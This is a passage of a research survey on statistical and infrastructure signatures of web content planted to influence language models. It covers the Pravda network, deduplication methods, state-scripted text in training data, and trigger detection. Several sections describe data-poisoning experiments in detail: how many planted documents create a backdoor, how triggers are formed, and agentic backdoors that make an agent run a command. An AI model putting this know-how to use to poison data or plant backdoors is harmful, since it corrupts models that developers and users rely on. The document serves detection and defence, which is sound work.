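# Statistical and infrastructure signatures of planted web content

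## Planted content, web crawls and what counts as a signature

Language models learn from text that programs called crawlers copy from the open web, and chatbots look up more of it while they answer questions. Anyone who can publish a page can try to influence both. Planted content consists of pages or edits that one party publishes for crawlers, search engines or datasets to pick up, and that appear to come from independent sources. Organic content is what people or organisations produce for their own purposes without coordinating. Investigators seldom have direct evidence of planting, such as a leaked plan, so they look for signatures, which are measurable traits that are more likely to appear in planted content than in organic content. A paragraph that recurs on hundreds of sites may be a signature, as may a dozen news sites on one server.

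Such a trait is weaker evidence of planted content the more often it also appears on ordinary pages. On the web it often does, partly because of how crawlers and dataset builders handle pages.

### From page to model

A crawler is a program that copies web pages and follows links and site listings to find more. AI companies run their own, but many training datasets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new snapshot about once a month. Each snapshot is a fixed copy of part of the web over a known period. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the August snapshot covers 7 to 20 August and holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. Of the page addresses, 0.7 billion were new, so the crawler had visited roughly two thirds of them before.

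Developers then cut the archive down, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the steps with document counts. Its developers took 104 snapshots, up to the end of 2024, and extracted the plain text of 252.6 billion documents. They used simple rules to remove known spam and adult sites, non-English texts, texts of extreme length, and texts full of symbols or internal repetition, which left 38.8 billion documents. To find duplicates, they computed a short fingerprint of each text, identical for identical texts, and found that 67% of the pool consisted of surplus exact copies. Of the 12.8 billion documents left, they removed another 23% as near-duplicates, texts that differ only in small edits such as a new header. A last pass over repeated passages inside documents left 9.7 billion. They sorted these by topic and quality, then sampled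 from them to get the 3.15 billion web documents in the final training mix.

Developers differ in which copy of a duplicated text they keep. The Olmo team kept the most recently crawled member of each group of near-duplicates, while *CORTEX* (2026), which describes another dataset built on Common Crawl, keeps the earliest occurrence of identical texts within a snapshot. Under the Olmo rule, if a site copies a newspaper's article a month later, the copy can replace the newspaper's version in the data. The Olmo team also removed near-duplicates separately in each of 32 parts of its pool, so a text that appeared with slight changes on a thousand sites could survive in at most 32 copies, and finding the rest requires the raw crawl.

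Chatbots can also find a page through search, which is faster than waiting for it to enter training data. OpenAI runs one crawler for training and another for search, and a site owner can allow either one alone. If the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Anthropic lists three robots, one each for model development, search and fetching pages at a user's direction. A page can appear in an answer as soon as a search index holds it, whereas the newest web page in the Olmo training data was about a year old when the report came out.

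For one type of text, comments that a stranger leaves under someone else's article, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put a number on the whole training route. They treated it as a chain of conditions and multiplied the probabilities, each one conditional on the steps before it:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

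Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot and replaced real comments in the stored copies with their own text. Extraction kept 71.9% of the insertions, and 5.5% of the pages that held them passed the Olmo 3 filters. Multiplied together, these rates suggest that about 0.13% of pages could carry a planted comment through the pipeline. Text in automated advertising never appeared in the extracted page. The true figure for this pipeline could well be lower, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites and some sites that look open in a stored copy may block bots. Other developers' filters may give a different figure.

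### Planted, organic and coordinated content

Coordination means common control or planning behind pages that look separate, and it can be innocent. When a news agency sends out a report, hundreds of subscribing newspapers may print the same paragraphs within the hour. They share a feed and a contract, but each paper has its own owner and prints the report for its own readers, and would do so even if web crawlers didn't exist. A test that looked only for identical text published at the same time would flag all of these papers, although none of them planted anything.

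The best-documented case of planting is the Pravda network. VIGINUM, the French agency against foreign digital interference, started from a single site aimed at France and traced the rest between September and December 2023. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes at least 193 sites. Of these, 147 were local news portals for Russian and Ukrainian places, the oldest from 2013. Another 41, for Russian speakers in Ukraine, appeared during 2022. The other five had "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their names and began publishing for western countries in June 2023. The sites published only material copied from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and the websites of local institutions, much of it machine-translated for foreign readers. "Pravda network" now usually means the part aimed at foreign countries, which kept growing after it was exposed. *Russia's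 so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide*, an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) with the Finnish company Check First, found that by early 2025 it had 140 subdomains for more than 83 countries and regions, and that technical traces tied it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The EU sanctioned Tigerweb and its founder, Yevgeni Shevchenko, later that year, but DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) still counts more than 150 sites in April 2026, in more than eighty languages. The German site, however, averaged about 100 articles a day in June 2026, far below its average since 2023, according to an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR relayed in Centrum.cz's Czech article *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

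The text alone is weak evidence of whether content is planted, which depends on who runs the site and why. The same TASS dispatch is agency copy in a newspaper that subscribes to TASS but planted content on a Pravda site. A credit line doesn't distinguish the two, since VIGINUM found that the French Pravda site names its source at the foot of every article. One operator runs the Pravda portals, which look like separate outlets. VIGINUM's tests, in which a narrow query on a current event could bring the French site up first on Google, suggested that the operator had optimized the portals for search engines.

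It is less certain that the operator also meant to target language models. In 2024 VIGINUM described the aim as favourable coverage of the war for a wide audience, and DFRLab stresses evading EU sanctions on Russian media. The idea that the network exists mainly to fill training data, a tactic now known as LLM grooming (after "large language model"), came later and is inferred from the network's behaviour. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that put the idea forward, itself wrote of "potential" grooming. The network meets the definition of planting even if it was aimed only at search engines.

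The 147 oldest portals VIGINUM identified are a harder case. Many of them mostly reported sports events, festivals and local institutions, with some political items from state media mixed in. Their identical graphic design and similar sections point to a common administrator. An investigator who saw only this in, say, 2015 would have had good evidence of coordination but little evidence of planting.

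### Flooding and targeted insertion

People plant content in two ways that leave different traces. One is flooding, which means publishing very many pages that repeat a claim, as the Pravda network does. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents of the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American, British and EU sanctions, and InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises them. They include a flooding project for Germany, with about 200,000 web pages and hundreds of edits a month, meant to push chosen narratives in search results and AI systems. The documents state the intent, which investigators of the Pravda network have to infer, but they are plans and do not show that the pages changed any model.

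To measure how planted text affects a model, Graf and colleagues trained small models on web text containing a trace of planted opinion, for example that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. They measured how often each model gave the higher probability to a completion that favoured the planted side. With planted text at 0.001% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), the rate was 63.7% for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, against 52.5% for a clean model. A hundred times as much planted text raised the rate only to 71.5%. Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The rate was then 53.6% with the smallest amount of planted text, against 51.3% for the clean model. Commercial models are far larger and go through much more of this later training, so these results are weak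 evidence of how large the effect would be in them.

Tests of deployed chatbots have produced very different counts. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for 34 European languages, cites an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of responses. In the NDR test that Centrum.cz reports, chatbots named the network as a source in 2 of 30 queries. These results do not contradict each other, because a chatbot can repeat a claim without citing the network, and the claim can come from another page. A citation is better evidence of live retrieval from the network's site than a repeated claim is.

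A developer can filter out a flood of planted content by dropping its domains, but only those that someone has already identified. The TildeOpen developers dropped the Pravda network's domains, and consider themselves legally required to remove domains under EU sanctions.

Targeted insertion uses a few hundred pages, or one well-timed edit. Graf and colleagues cite experiments by Souly and colleagues (2025) in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, whatever the size of the model or its dataset. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, which is a string or phrase that training has linked to that behaviour. Carlini and colleagues (2024) showed how an attacker can get text into a dataset without spreading it across the web. They bought expired domains that published datasets still pointed to, and examined edits to Wikipedia, which developers copy periodically.

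An insertion of this size leaves almost none of the traces of a flood. It may involve no network of sites and no conspicuous output, and the text need not repeat anything that deduplication would catch. It may still leave an odd string or an edit with a suspicious date. The contrast with a flood weakens when the attacker cannot choose which pages will reach the dataset. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, someone who wants 250 comments in the training data has to try to post on about 190,000 pages. That attack would look like a flood of spam to the websites, even though it would look like a small insertion in the finished dataset.

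### The likelihood ratio

The measure of a signature's strength is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(trait | planted) / P(trait | organic)

The vertical bar means "given that the page is". A ratio of 1 means the trait carries no information. Multiplying the prior odds that a page is planted by the ratio gives the odds after observing the trait.

Suppose that 100 pages in a collection of 100,000 are planted, which makes the starting odds 1 to 999. Suppose also that 90% of the planted pages share their text with another site, but so do 60% of the organic pages, so the ratio between the two rates is 1.5. An investigator who flags every page with shared text ends up with about 60,000 pages, of which 90 are planted, or one in 667. Shared text is therefore close to useless for picking out planted pages, even though nearly all of them have it. A trait found in only 5% of the planted pages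 and 0.05% of the organic ones has a ratio of 100. It flags 55 pages, of which 5 are planted, or one in eleven, so it is strong evidence where it occurs. Its absence doesn't show that a page is organic, since 95 of the 100 planted pages lack it too.

Those percentages are invented, but heavy duplication among ordinary pages is real. Besides the 67% in *Olmo 3*, *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that exact deduplication reduced 184.9 billion documents, drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, to 41.4 billion. Many of these copies come from the crawler revisiting the same page, so the share of pages with a copy on another site must be smaller. *Olmo 3* also cites earlier work in which a high number of copies was associated with better quality, whereas someone looking for planted text would hope for the opposite.

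Passing the filters is one trait that has been measured for both planted and natural comments. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2% of the pages with their natural comments. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.76, but they did not consider the difference significant. Failing is no more informative, with rates of 94.5% and 92.8% and a ratio of 1.02. The filters look for poor text, so they don't distinguish well-written planted comments from natural ones.

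A ratio also depends on which organic pages are used for the denominator. Regional newspapers that buy agency copy routinely publish text that appears word for word on other sites, while personal blogs rarely do. If the suspected site is a news portal, a ratio calculated from blogs will make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

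## The same text on many pages

Regional newspapers share so much text that finding the same paragraph in two of them proves little. Copying is useful evidence only if an investigator can measure how alike two pages are, search billions of pages for similar ones, and compare the result with the amount of copying on ordinary pages.

### Shingles, Jaccard similarity and MinHash

The fingerprints that dataset builders use to find exact copies fail as soon as a site changes a date or adds a header, because any change to the text produces a different fingerprint. To find near-duplicates, programs cut each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a fixed number of words. With five-word shingles, the sentence "The minister opened the new bridge today" gives three: "The minister opened the new", "minister opened the new bridge" and "opened the new bridge today". If A and B are the sets of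 shingles in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity J of two texts is the number of shingles that both contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. A 400-word article with no repeated phrases has 396 five-word shingles. If an editor replaces one word in the middle, five shingles change, so the two versions share 391 shingles out of 401 and J is 0.975. Ten widely spaced replacements lower J to 0.78. A thorough rewording leaves hardly any shingles intact.

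Comparing every pair of pages directly would take far too long. C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, has about 360 million pages and therefore about 65 quadrillion pairs. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, replaces each text with a short list of numbers. A hash function assigns an effectively random number to every shingle, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Across two texts, every shingle is equally likely to receive the smallest number. Their minimums match only if that shingle appears in both, which happens with probability J. The program repeats this with, for example, 100 hash functions. The proportion of functions on which the texts agree estimates J, with a standard error of 0.04 when J is 0.8.

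Shorter lists don't reduce the number of pairs, so programs add a step called banding. They divide each list into b bands of r numbers, or rows, and compare two texts only if they agree on every row of at least one band. For a pair with similarity s, all the rows in a given band agree with probability s^r, so every band fails with probability (1 − s^r)^b. This gives

P(pair found) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

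With 20 bands of 5 rows, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 matches in any given band with probability 0.8^5, or 0.328, and fails to match in all 20 with probability 0.672^20, or 0.0004. The program therefore finds the pair with probability 0.9996. A pair with a similarity of 0.3 matches in a given band with probability 0.0024, and the program finds it with probability of about 0.05.

More rows per band make the cut-off sharper. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used 450 bands of 20 rows (their paper has the letters b and r the other way round). The formula gives these probabilities for the two settings:

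| Similarity of the pair | 20 bands of 5 rows | 450 bands of 20 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | below 0.0000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.0004 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.995 |

Banding only produces candidate pairs, so Lee and colleagues then computed the actual Jaccard similarity and the edit similarity of each pair, and kept those where both were above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 minus the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. They then joined matching pairs into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three fall into one cluster even when A and C differ a good deal, so the texts in a very large cluster are not necessarily copies of one text.

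Moses Charikar's SimHash (2002) needs less storage because it reduces a whole text to one fingerprint, commonly of 64 bits. It first converts each shingle to 64 bits. For each bit position, it adds one for every shingle with a 1 there and subtracts one for every shingle with a 0. The fingerprint has a 1 wherever the total is positive. A small edit flips the sign of only a few totals, so the fingerprints of near-duplicates differ in only a few bits.

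SimHash estimates cosine similarity, which treats each text's shingle counts as a vector. The cosine is 1 if two texts have the same shingles in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. If the angle between the two vectors is θ radians, each bit of the texts' SimHashes matches with probability 1 − θ/π. At a cosine of 0.2, about 36 of 64 bits match on average, which is only one standard deviation (4 bits) above the average of 32 for unrelated texts. SimHash can therefore find near-complete copies, but it's almost useless for pages that share only a few paragraphs.

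Lee and colleagues searched for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They joined the documents into one long sequence and sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. Repeated passages are then next to each other in the sorted list, so a program can find them all in a single pass.

### How much ordinary pages repeat

Lee and colleagues applied both methods to four English datasets. Near-duplicates made up 13.63% of RealNews (a collection of news articles from Common Crawl), 4.86% of a benchmark of single sentences from news commentary, 3.04% of C4, and 0.39% of Wikipedia. Shared passages were more common. In RealNews, 19.4% of the tokens belonged to a passage that also occurred elsewhere in the dataset, as did 7.18% of those in C4. The builders of both datasets had already removed duplicates by simpler methods, so the raw pages must have contained more.

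Most of the near-duplicate clusters in C4 were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members and the largest had 250,933. One 61-word passage about wedding decorations appeared word for word 61,036 times, and a notice about downloading a wallpaper image appeared 40,340 times. Some of this text is spam, and some of it may come from a single operator, but there is no sign that anyone wrote it to change what readers or models believe. A count in the tens of thousands therefore doesn't prove that a text was planted. The likelihood ratio also depends on the dataset, since an ordinary news page in RealNews is more than four times as likely as an ordinary web page in C4 to have a near-duplicate in the same dataset.

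In the newer corpora, as in the Olmo pool, much of the repetition comes from crawlers returning to the same pages. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) took every page from the websites of known state media outlets in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large datasets built from Common Crawl. This gave them 118 million articles from 136 countries, but deduplicating across the whole collection would have left 58 million. FineWeb removes duplicates only within a snapshot, so many of the extra articles are probably the same page captured on a later visit.

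The share of state media also differs greatly between languages. State outlets supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, and governments control the editorial line of more than half of those. In English, the share is between 0.2% and 0.6% in every snapshot. A Uyghur page that repeats state media is therefore much less surprising than an English one.

Among English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last steep rise, from late 2024, to publishers blocking crawlers rather than to flooding. The number of pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. An earlier jump, in 2016, came from controlled outlets, whose pages more than doubled in number. These figures apply the 2025 labels to every year, but with the 2022 labels the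 share still rises from 33% to 82%.

### State-scripted text in Chinese training data

Li and colleagues searched by web address, which can only find a state outlet's text on its own site. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched by wording instead. They looked for text from two collections of what they call state-coordinated media, news that the Chinese state scripts or curates. The first held 530,694 articles (423,134 after cleaning and deduplication) published in party and commercial newspapers from 2012 to 2022, which an earlier study had traced to scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. The second held 198,872 articles (198,693 after cleaning and deduplication) from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and distributes approved news.

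The researchers compared the state-coordinated articles with the 189.5 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl. Chinese has no spaces between words, so they first used a program to split the text into words, according to the study's companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* They then counted five-word shingles and treated a document as a match if its cosine similarity to at least one state-coordinated article was 0.2 or more.

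A cosine threshold of 0.2 is much less strict than the threshold for deduplication. Two texts of equal length with no internal repetition reach it when they share a fifth of their shingles, which corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of only 0.11. A MinHash search with 20 bands of 5 rows would find about one such pair in 3,000. Waight and colleagues chose a low threshold because a crawled page often contains advertisements and other articles around the copied text. If an article of 400 shingles appears in full on a page of 10,000 shingles, the article and the page have a cosine of 0.2 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.04.

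The rule matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents with political keywords, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% and was highest for documents about plenums of the party's Central Committee. The rate for documents that mentioned football or the weather was close to the overall rate.

Set phrases can recur in texts that nobody copied, so the researchers tested the rule in several ways. Two research assistants read a random sample of pairs at different levels of similarity and judged whether one text had copied from the other, or both from a third. For pairs between 0.2 and 0.3, just above the threshold, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%, and both percentages rose with similarity. The assistants agreed on 88.2% of all pairs, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). By the stricter assistant's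 count, up to one match in seven near the threshold could be coincidence. The assistants read only pairs with scripted newspaper articles, so applying this error rate to the app's articles is an assumption.

The football and weather pages provide another check, because they should have matched about as often as pages on party plenums if common Chinese phrases had produced the matches. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Chinese political writing is full of prescribed formulas, which a local official may repeat without copying any particular article. Waight and colleagues believe that the spread of this standard language is probably a more common cause of matches than the reprinting of scripted articles. When the assistants judged whether the two texts in a pair had the same main subject, they most often answered that there was no main subject, typically because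 the crawled page combined several items.

The researchers also ran the same rule on 745,640 articles from the Chinese Wikipedia, a collection of similar size, and matched 0.13% of CulturaX. State-coordinated text matched about 12 times as often. The paper gives more prominence to a ratio of 41, which compares the state-coordinated matches with the number of documents hosted on Wikipedia. That count leaves out copies of Wikipedia text on other sites, so 12 is the fairer figure.

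Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in CulturaX. The list of known sites is incomplete, but a search by address would evidently miss most of this text. Li and colleagues searched by address and found that state media supply 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2. The two studies use different corpora and definitions of state media, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

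CulturaX is public, but the training data of commercial models is not. To test whether that data included similar text, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did common phrases from the ordinary Chinese web. Messing, a co-author, has since reported substantially higher rates for newer models. The team also trained Llama 2 further, an open model whose original training data contained little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese questions were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. Unscripted state news on the same topics had a weaker effect. The scripted articles came last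 in the model's training, which probably made their influence larger than it would be in ordinary training.

The overlap is good evidence that the wording has a common origin, but it hardly helps to establish whether anyone placed it on the web for crawlers to find. Waight and colleagues think the influence on models has so far been indirect and unintended. The scripted articles are certainly coordinated, since newspapers with different names print them on a central directive, but their intended readers are Chinese.

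### Innocent copies

Two news sites most often carry the same article because it came from a news agency. Lee and colleagues found two otherwise identical texts, one beginning with the place name "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)", for the Associated Press. Another pair consisted of the same Reuters report on motorcycles with and without a photo caption in front. A newspaper that subscribes to an agency normally names it, and an investigator can ask either party about the contract. A credit line alone is not enough, since the French Pravda site also names its sources. Disclosing who publishes the page and on what terms they obtained the text matters more.

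If the terms are not public, an investigator can remove the shared articles and look at what remains. A regional newspaper should still have local reporting and staff who can be reached by phone. Nothing would remain on the Portal Kombat sites, because VIGINUM found no original material there. Agency subscribers also choose different stories from the feed, whereas sites under one operator may carry the same selection every day. The scripted Chinese articles would pass part of this test, because the newspapers that print them are real and have other content. They fail on disclosure if readers cannot see that a party body wrote them.

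The text shared by product descriptions is usually a template. C4 contains pages that advertise parking near different restaurants, and pages that sell flights between different pairs of cities, with only the names changed. Such pages produce large clusters, but they typically sit on one site under one company's name, so they don't look independent. Counting the sites in a cluster instead of the pages removes most of them, but not a manufacturer's description that hundreds of shops have pasted into their catalogues. The named product and the offer to sell it explain the copying in that case.

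Licences, privacy notices and similar boilerplate appear on vast numbers of unrelated sites. They generally take up a small part of the page, so an investigator can either compare just the main articles or discard any shingle that occurs on thousands of sites before measuring similarity. Some boilerplate on the Chinese web is evidence of copying. The ordinary phrases that models completed for Waight and colleagues included several disclaimers in which a site explains that it has reprinted an article to spread information and doesn't necessarily endorse it. These notices are common enough for models to have memorized them, and a site that posts one is acknowledging that the text comes from elsewhere.

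Scraped mirrors are much harder to tell from planted content. These sites copy other sites automatically, often to earn advertising money. Content aggregators were especially common among the sites with the most near-duplicates in RealNews. A mirror may copy articles without permission or without naming the source, its owner may be impossible to identify, and the original publisher may have nothing to do with it. Among the sites with the most matches in CulturaX, Waight and colleagues found a biotechnology company with 1,892 documents and a machine manufacturer with 1,571, the same number as a newspaper site that belongs to the party's Central Committee. The companies may have copied news to attract visitors from search engines, or someone else may have taken over their addresses, and the text would be the same in either case.

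The choice of articles can help somewhat to distinguish commercial copying from planting. A site that copies for advertising revenue has reason to take whatever draws visitors, so it should cover roughly the same range of subjects as its sources, while a planter has reason to favour particular claims. But the older Portal Kombat sites carried few political items, so an indiscriminate mirror would look much like them without evidence about who runs it.

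### What deduplication does to the evidence

Developers remove duplicates partly because models trained on them copy more of their training data. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 before and after deduplication and had them generate text without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the model's output consisted of passages of at least 50 tokens copied from its training data. For the model trained on data with near-duplicates removed, the figure was 0.19%. Deduplication also makes flooding less effective, since a thousand copies of a planted page may be reduced to one. But the remaining copy looks like any other document, so an investigator who examines the finished dataset can no longer see that there were a thousand.

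The copy that survives deduplication may also come from a different site than the original, so a search by address can miss the first site that published a planted claim. Waight and colleagues note this problem for Wikipedia's texts in CulturaX. CulturaX's developers had deduplicated it before the study began, so the study's 3.1 million matches don't show how many pages on the open web carried the same wording.

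Removing repeated passages instead of whole documents can do a different kind of damage. Lee and colleagues warn that attribution lines often recur across documents, so deduplication may delete the attribution and leave the content. An agency report could lose its credit this way, which would remove the clearest sign that the copying was innocent.

Copy counts can also mislead after deduplication. Suppose one text appears on a thousand sites for one month, and another stays on a single site through fifty snapshots. A dataset that removes duplicates within each snapshot may keep one copy of the first text and fifty of the second. The number of copies then reflects how long a text stayed online and is a poor measure of how many sites published it.

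An investigator can recover the true count from the raw crawl. Lee and colleagues used about 41.5 kilowatt-hours to find the near-duplicates in C4, and their method's energy use should grow roughly in proportion to the number of documents. At that rate, the Olmo developers' 38.8 billion documents before deduplication would take about 4,500 kilowatt-hours. A developer could avoid the recount by saving each cluster's number of copies and their addresses when removing the duplicates.

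## Rare strings that could act as triggers

Pages planted to make a model respond to a trigger may share only a short string, the trigger itself. A near-duplicate search won't pair these pages, because a few shared characters hardly raise their similarity, so deduplication leaves them in the data.

### Why triggers tend to be rare

A model learns to predict what follows a string from all the places where the string occurs in its training data. Suppose nonsense follows a string in 250 planted documents. If ordinary pages contain the string three times, nonsense follows it in 250 of 253 cases. If they contain it a million times, nonsense follows it in 0.025% of cases, and the planted examples barely change the model's predictions.

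*Poisoning the Genome* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models of DNA, makes the same point about language. A planted association with a common word has to compete with all the ordinary text that contains the word, while a rare or invented word has almost no such text. The paper adds that token frequency also matters and can differ from the frequency of the whole string. An extremely rare DNA sequence can still end in one of the most common tokens in the data. One of the paper's three triggers failed, which the paper attributes to how the model splits sequences into tokens and to the contents of the training data.

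Rare triggers are not always preferable. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) studied distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output, and found that backdoors passed to the second model more reliably when the trigger's tokens were frequent in the distillation data.

### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered through the data. They normally used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times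 as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

Every planted document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger (a short keyword in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, they gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, of what it wrote. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 planted documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, so an investigator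 can't dismiss a string just because it accounts for a tiny share of a corpus.

In a second experiment, the team continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on documents in which three Latin-looking words preceded a switch from English to German. The model learned to switch languages after this phrase and mostly ignored similar phrases. Planted documents have to repeat the same string to create a trigger this specific, so an exact search is worthwhile.

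The results have several limits. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the Pythia backdoor. Backdoors from pretraining also did not survive post-training, though the team tested this on small models with a simple method. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, but Anthropic considers getting pages into a dataset the main obstacle for real attackers, more than the number of pages they need.

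*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models whose developers openly planted two harmless triggers in the pretraining data, each made of three Latin words. The largest model, with 24 billion parameters, switched to French or German, depending on the trigger, in about 99% of cases. But the developers used 25,600 examples for each trigger, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues used, so the result doesn't test whether 250 documents are enough.

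Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more complex behaviour, running one particular command. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and turned each into an agent, a program that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. When planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents, a rare trigger made the largest model issue the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of the test prompts. With 2,500 documents, the rate fell to 1.4%, measured in a single training run. That weak backdoor took ten times as many documents as the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, so their figure probably doesn't hold for every behaviour. Unlike theirs, this backdoor survived later training, which in this case turned the model into an agent.

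### Searching a corpus for an unknown trigger

An investigator who doesn't know the trigger can still search for strings with the traits it should have. The investigator first counts how often every string occurs in the corpus, then keeps those that are rare overall but occur on many hosts, for example in a few hundred documents on at least fifty hosts. A string that occurs on only one host is more likely to be part of that site's template. Finally, the investigator checks whether the same kind of text follows each remaining string wherever it occurs.

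The counting depends on a sorted index like the one Lee and colleagues used to find repeated passages. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes such an index for 5 trillion tokens from four open datasets. The index can count a string of any length and retrieve documents in which several strings occur together. In *Infini-gram mini* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues built a compressed version that is 44% the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes, including three releases of Common Crawl, and estimated that indexing all of Common Crawl would take about 1,200 days on one machine or 19 hours on 1,500 machines. Their index uses raw characters instead of tokens, which is useful for strings of unusual symbols.

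Both tools need a string to look up, and the datasets contain too many strings to try each one. The *Infini-gram* datasets have at least 2 quadrillion different sequences of tokens. Xu and colleagues could count a short string within 0.4 seconds, but at that speed a billion lookups, one after another, would take more than twelve years. The investigator therefore has to find candidates by listing every sequence that occurs a few hundred times in the sorted index, and then look up which hosts they appear on.

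If a model has already produced something odd, the investigator can start from its output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a model's answer and finds the passages that appear word for word in its training data, which for the largest model covers 3.2 billion documents. A search takes about 4.5 seconds. The paper warns that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The tool also depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in pieces of code broke the longer matches into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

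Searching is easier when the source is already known. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. The paper scanned more than 443 million documents in FineWeb and found one maze page, with a timestamp that matched Common Crawl's copy to the second. The two crawls it scanned held 36 such pages, and it estimates that FineWeb's filters keep about 3% of them. At that rate, the raw crawl would need about 8,000 planted pages for 250 to remain in the filtered dataset.

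### Measuring the association

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a common measure of how strongly a string goes together with a kind of text:

PMI(x; y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x) is the share of documents that contain the string, P(y) is the share that contain the kind of text in question, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both. If the string and the kind of text are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. Suppose a string occurs in 250 documents, 240 of them contain gibberish, and 0.1% of all documents in the corpus contain gibberish. Gibberish is then 960 times as common in documents with the string as in the whole corpus, and the PMI is 9.9.

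PMI is unreliable for small counts. If a string occurs in only one document and that document happens to contain gibberish, its PMI is 10.0, higher than that of the string with 240 matches. An investigator should therefore set a minimum number of documents or add a significance test.

The choice of y also matters, because the random tokens after the trigger were different in each document that Souly and colleagues planted. A program that looked for the same words after the string would have missed the pattern. The program has to recognise the type of text instead, for example by using a language identifier to find a switch to German or a clean model's perplexity to find gibberish.

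The same comparison can be applied to the words within a string. If words occurred independently, the probability of a phrase would be the product of its words' frequencies. OLMoTrace calculates this product for the tokens of each matching passage and keeps the passages with the lowest values. Liu and colleagues found that this led to more relevant documents than keeping the longest passages. PMI also compares the product with how often the phrase actually occurs.

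### Chance and the innocent explanations

Each Common Crawl release that Xu and colleagues indexed held between 8 and 10 terabytes of extracted text, or roughly 10^13 characters if most take one byte. There are 26^10 possible strings of ten letters, about 1.4 × 10^14. If the text consisted of random letters, the expected number of occurrences of a given string would be

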